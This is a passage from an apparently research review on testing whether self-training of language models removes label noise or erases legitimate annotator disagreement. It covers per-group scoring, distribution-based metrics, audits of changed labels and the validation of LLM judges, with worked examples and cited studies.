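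Repeated labels can also show roughly how much disagreement slips could cause. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of comments. Annotators saw 96 comments again in later batches and repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time. If each group of three had shared one view and differed only through slips at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 10% of comments. Most of the disagreement therefore looks stable, although 96 comments are a small sample and may have been easier than average.

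### Scoring by person and by group

Suppose self-training raises a model's agreement with 80% of annotators from 85% to 90%, and lowers its agreement with the other 20% from 75% to 70%. Average agreement rises from 83% (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 75) to 86% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70). The developer reports this three-point gain, which doesn't show that agreement with a fifth of the annotators fell by five points.

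To tell removed noise from lost disagreement, a researcher needs to know who gave each label and score the model's agreement with each person or group separately. If self-training only removed random mistakes, agreement should rise for every group, since every group makes them. If agreement rises for one group and falls for another, that suggests the model has moved towards the first group's preferences.

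This test needs many labels when the minority group is small. If the old and new models give different answers on 15% of the minority's items, it takes about 240 labels from that minority for a five-point fall to be twice its standard error. If the minority makes up one in five of a randomly recruited pool, collecting that many takes about 1,200 labels in total.

Age and gender predict most labels poorly, so a developer may do better to group people by how they labelled earlier items. She then has to test the model on different items, because if she picks out the people who disagree with it and scores it against the same labels, she is certain to find a group it serves badly. Even a real fall in the model's agreement with a group doesn't always mean that legitimate disagreement has been lost. On a factual task, the model may have stopped repeating a false belief that the group shares.

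*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which the relevant groups were known in advance. Three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. A three-to-three tie has no majority, so the researchers assigned the single label at random. On those tweets, an ordinary accuracy score measures agreement with a random label, while separate scores for the two groups would show which group's judgments the model reproduces.

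In most datasets, the people a text attacks are a small part of the annotator pool. The model in *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) predicts each annotator's rating of a possibly offensive text, identifies the group the text targets, and combines the two to estimate how that group's members would rate it. It was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much the ratings would vary. Questions about people's experiences online could replace much of the demographic information.

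A developer could use such predictions to find comments on which a self-trained model and the targeted group probably disagree. She would still need to ask members of the group about a sample of these comments, because predictions based on few of their labels may be wrong in the same way as the self-trained model.

Another test is to compare the models using different panels of annotators. In jury learning, developed by Gordon and others, a model predicts how each annotator would label an item, and a moderator chooses whose predicted votes count. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, moderators chose panels that were more diverse than the full annotator pool, which changed 14% of toxicity decisions. If a self-trained model beats the baseline with one reasonable panel but loses with another, its gain depends on whom the developer wants to serve.

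Scores for individuals could also be used to test attempts to make self-training pluralistic. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) runs ICM, the search for labels that predict one another, separately for each persona, on the assumption that a person's position on one issue limits their likely positions on related ones. But people hold some views that don't fit together, and a search for coherent labels may remove these inconsistencies. Comparing the labels with the answers of people who fit the persona would show how often this happens.

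### Scoring against the spread of labels

If seven people in ten prefer a brief reply, a model that gives the brief reply a 70% chance of being preferred has learned the size of the majority as well as which reply is more popular. Testing for this requires several labels per item and a model that outputs probabilities. The Learning with Disagreements competitions, which Leonardelli and colleagues helped to organise, score models on how closely their probabilities match the split among annotators. Their main measure in 2023 was cross-entropy, with each label weighted by the share of annotators who chose it. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the same average penalty.

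Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the share of people who chose each label, and the model's probabilities, each with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the shares and the probabilities, and runs from 0 to 2 for two labels. Here are all three measures for the 70/30 split.

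| Model's probability for the brief reply | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 95.5% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The 95.5% comes from the earlier example of a model retrained mostly on its own labels. That model picks the more popular reply every time, so its accuracy against a majority vote is perfect, but it does worse on all three measures than a model that always predicts 50%.

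If self-training has removed only noise, the model's probabilities should approach 0 or 100% where people's primary labels agree and stay in between where they differ. If it has erased disagreement, they will approach 0 or 100% on divided items too. A developer therefore has to correct the shares of human labels for flips before comparing them with the model's probabilities. Otherwise, on the dataset of sums, she would reward a model for giving wrong answers a 30% chance.

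Cross-entropy also has a minimum that depends on how divided people are, 0.61 for a 70/30 split and 0 for a unanimous one. In the 2023 competition, the best score was 0.185 on a dataset where annotators agreed fully on 86% of items, and 0.472 on a dataset where they agreed fully on 42%. Because the minimum rises with disagreement, this gap doesn't show that models handled the second dataset worse. Bazaid and Zubiaga avoid cross-entropy for another reason, which is that a language model gets an infinite penalty if it predicts that none of the three annotators would object when one would, unless the researcher caps the penalty at an arbitrary value. They prefer Manhattan distance, which is easy to interpret, to Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lacks some properties that such a measure should have.

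Scoring models against the distribution of labels instead of a single label can change which model looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexist tweets in which the team that ranked first when scored against majority votes ranked between 14th and 16th when scored against the distribution.

A model can lower its average distance from the annotators by hedging on everything, so a better average can mislead. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority votes and on the share of annotators who found each comment sexist. Training on shares brought the predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but in six of the eight it moved them further away on comments where all three annotators agreed. None of the models reliably identified which comments people disagreed about. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the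 best reached 0.67, while a simple method based on word counts reached 0.60. Reporting results separately for contested and unanimous items would reveal such hedging, as would checking whether the model is less certain about the contested ones.

Gordon and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A website has to remove a comment or leave it up, so even a model that reproduces the annotators' split perfectly may make decisions that many of them reject. Scoring the model against individual annotators is therefore more informative for a classifier that has to decide. For a reward model, the distribution itself matters, because the size of the gap between two replies' scores affects how an assistant learns.

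### Auditing the labels that changed

These scores are all averages. A developer can also examine the items where the self-trained model and the human label differ, since any gain or loss comes from them. She draws a random sample of these items, sorts it into questions of fact, taste and value, and hides which label came from the model. Experts check the factual items against evidence. For the others, she asks the annotators whose labels the model overrode to choose again.

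If self-training removed mistakes, experts should mostly side with the model on factual items. On other items, how often dissenters repeat their original choice would help separate mistakes from real disagreement. They would repeat it only 30% of the time in the error dataset, because their first label was a slip, and every time in the opinion dataset. If people slip 10% of the time and a quarter of people prefer the less popular answer, as in an earlier calculation, three quarters of the dissenting labels reflect a real preference and the rest are slips. The expected repeat rate is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. A sample of 200 overridden labels would measure that rate to within about six points.

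The sample should also include labels that the model did not change. If annotators see only the ones it changed, they may guess that someone doubts their answers, and either defend them or give in. For the same reason, the developer should not show them the model's explanations until they have chosen. Even a careful audit misses mistakes that the annotators and the model share, because their labels don't differ in those cases.

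Bazaid and Zubiaga's study shows how much such an audit can reveal beyond a score. On the combined test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a Macro-F1 of 0.80, and the better of the two Arabic models had 0.77. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that weights the sexist and non-sexist classes equally. GPT-5.6 Terra called too many comments sexist, while the Arabic models missed more of the comments that all three annotators found sexist.

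The researchers then sorted 245 of the errors by content. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. Of 73 sexist comments that only the Arabic models missed, many generalised about women in the middle of a longer story or said what roles women should have.

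The annotators mostly disagreed with GPT-5.6 Terra about the religious advice, though someone from outside these communities might agree with it. The study was meant to record the annotators' judgment, so a developer who sent those comments to outside "experts" would have replaced one group's values with another's and called it error correction. One weakness of the audit is that one person did all the sorting. Another is that it included only errors, so the counts don't show how often each kind of comment causes one.

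GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two Moroccan annotators who found just over half of the comments sexist, and 73% of the time with the one who found 35% sexist. The Arabic models' agreement with the three annotators varied by no more than three percentage points. Raw agreement can't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra judges comments as the stricter annotators do or just flags a lot of them, so the developer would still need to read the comments.

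### Model judges and divided raters

Going back to annotators is slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same modest sample of items. The developer leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the remaining annotators. The model beats that person if it does at least as well, or falls short by no more than a small margin, which is allowed because the model is cheaper. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

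This test is sensible for a task with a right answer, and it scores the model and the person against the same reference, but it can't detect whether a minority's preference has been erased. Among the five annotators who judged brief and friendly replies, Ana, Ben and Cleo always prefer the brief one, and a model could do the same. With Dan left out, the model agrees with three of the remaining four people on every divided pair, while Dan agrees only with Eva. The model easily beats Dan and Eva and ties with the others, so with enough pairs it would pass against all five without ever choosing a reply for its friendliness.

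Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine a different problem, in which a rater considers more than one answer reasonable. If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick, and an LLM judge that picks another reasonable answer appears to be wrong.

Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose reply A and 40 choose reply B. Each side might reject the other reply, or all 100 might accept either and choose almost arbitrarily. The labels are the same in both cases, but a model that always gives A fails 40 people in the first and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend that raters mark every answer they find acceptable. In their experiments, developers who validated judges with forced choices could end up with a much worse judge than if they had used these fuller responses.

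Their work adds a possibility that the two explanations of a higher score leave out. A changed label may neither correct a mistake nor erase a disagreement, because the annotator would have been content with either reply. This was probably common among the Malaysian participants in Chua and colleagues' study, who usually accepted more than one reply to a prompt. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement deconvolution gives a model no credit for an answer that a person would accept but wouldn't usually choose. Acceptability is also a limited measure, because an easy-going annotator may accept every reply and still clearly prefer one.

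### Which tests the self-training papers ran

The main papers on self-training relied on agreement with reference labels and on model judges. For the self-training loop SER, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the assistants trained with their reward models. On Anthropic's data, they found that the third round of self-training widened the gaps between reward scores for replies of similar quality. They interpret this as the model getting better at telling replies apart. The wider gaps could also reflect the loss of disagreement between people, which can't be detected with one human label per pair.

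Wen and colleagues had four human labels per item in their Alpaca test set, so they could have scored ICM against individual labelers and against the distribution of labels without collecting anything new. The revised version of their paper also compares two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with another Anthropic reward model as the judge. The assistant trained without human labels had about the same average score as the other, but it scored higher on chat and safety, where people's preferences matter more, and lower on mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check. Only people's own judgments could show whether the chat gain came from cleaner labels or from a closer match to the judge's scoring.

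In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, the assistant trained on ICM's labels won 71.7% of comparisons with one trained on human labels. The researchers don't identify the judge, and a win rate on moral questions means little unless we know whose moral views decided it.

| Test | SER | ICM | Moral values | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels from the same people | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | How many of the overridden labels were slips |
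| Scores by annotator or group | Not reported; only average accuracy against each dataset's labels | Not reported; used a majority vote of four people on Alpaca | Not reported; the bias check varied the people described, not the annotators | Whether some people lost while the average rose |
| Scores against the spread of labels | Not reported; plotted the model's score gaps without human shares | Not reported, although Alpaca's test items had four labels each | Not reported; ETHICS had already dropped ambiguous items | Whether the models became too certain on divided items |
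| Audit of changed labels | Not reported | Not reported; compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels containing random errors | Not reported | Whether experts or the dissenting annotators would accept the changes |
| Reference independent of annotators' opinions | None | Yes, for mathematics and bloggers' gender | None | For SER and the moral judgments, whether higher agreement means fewer mistakes |
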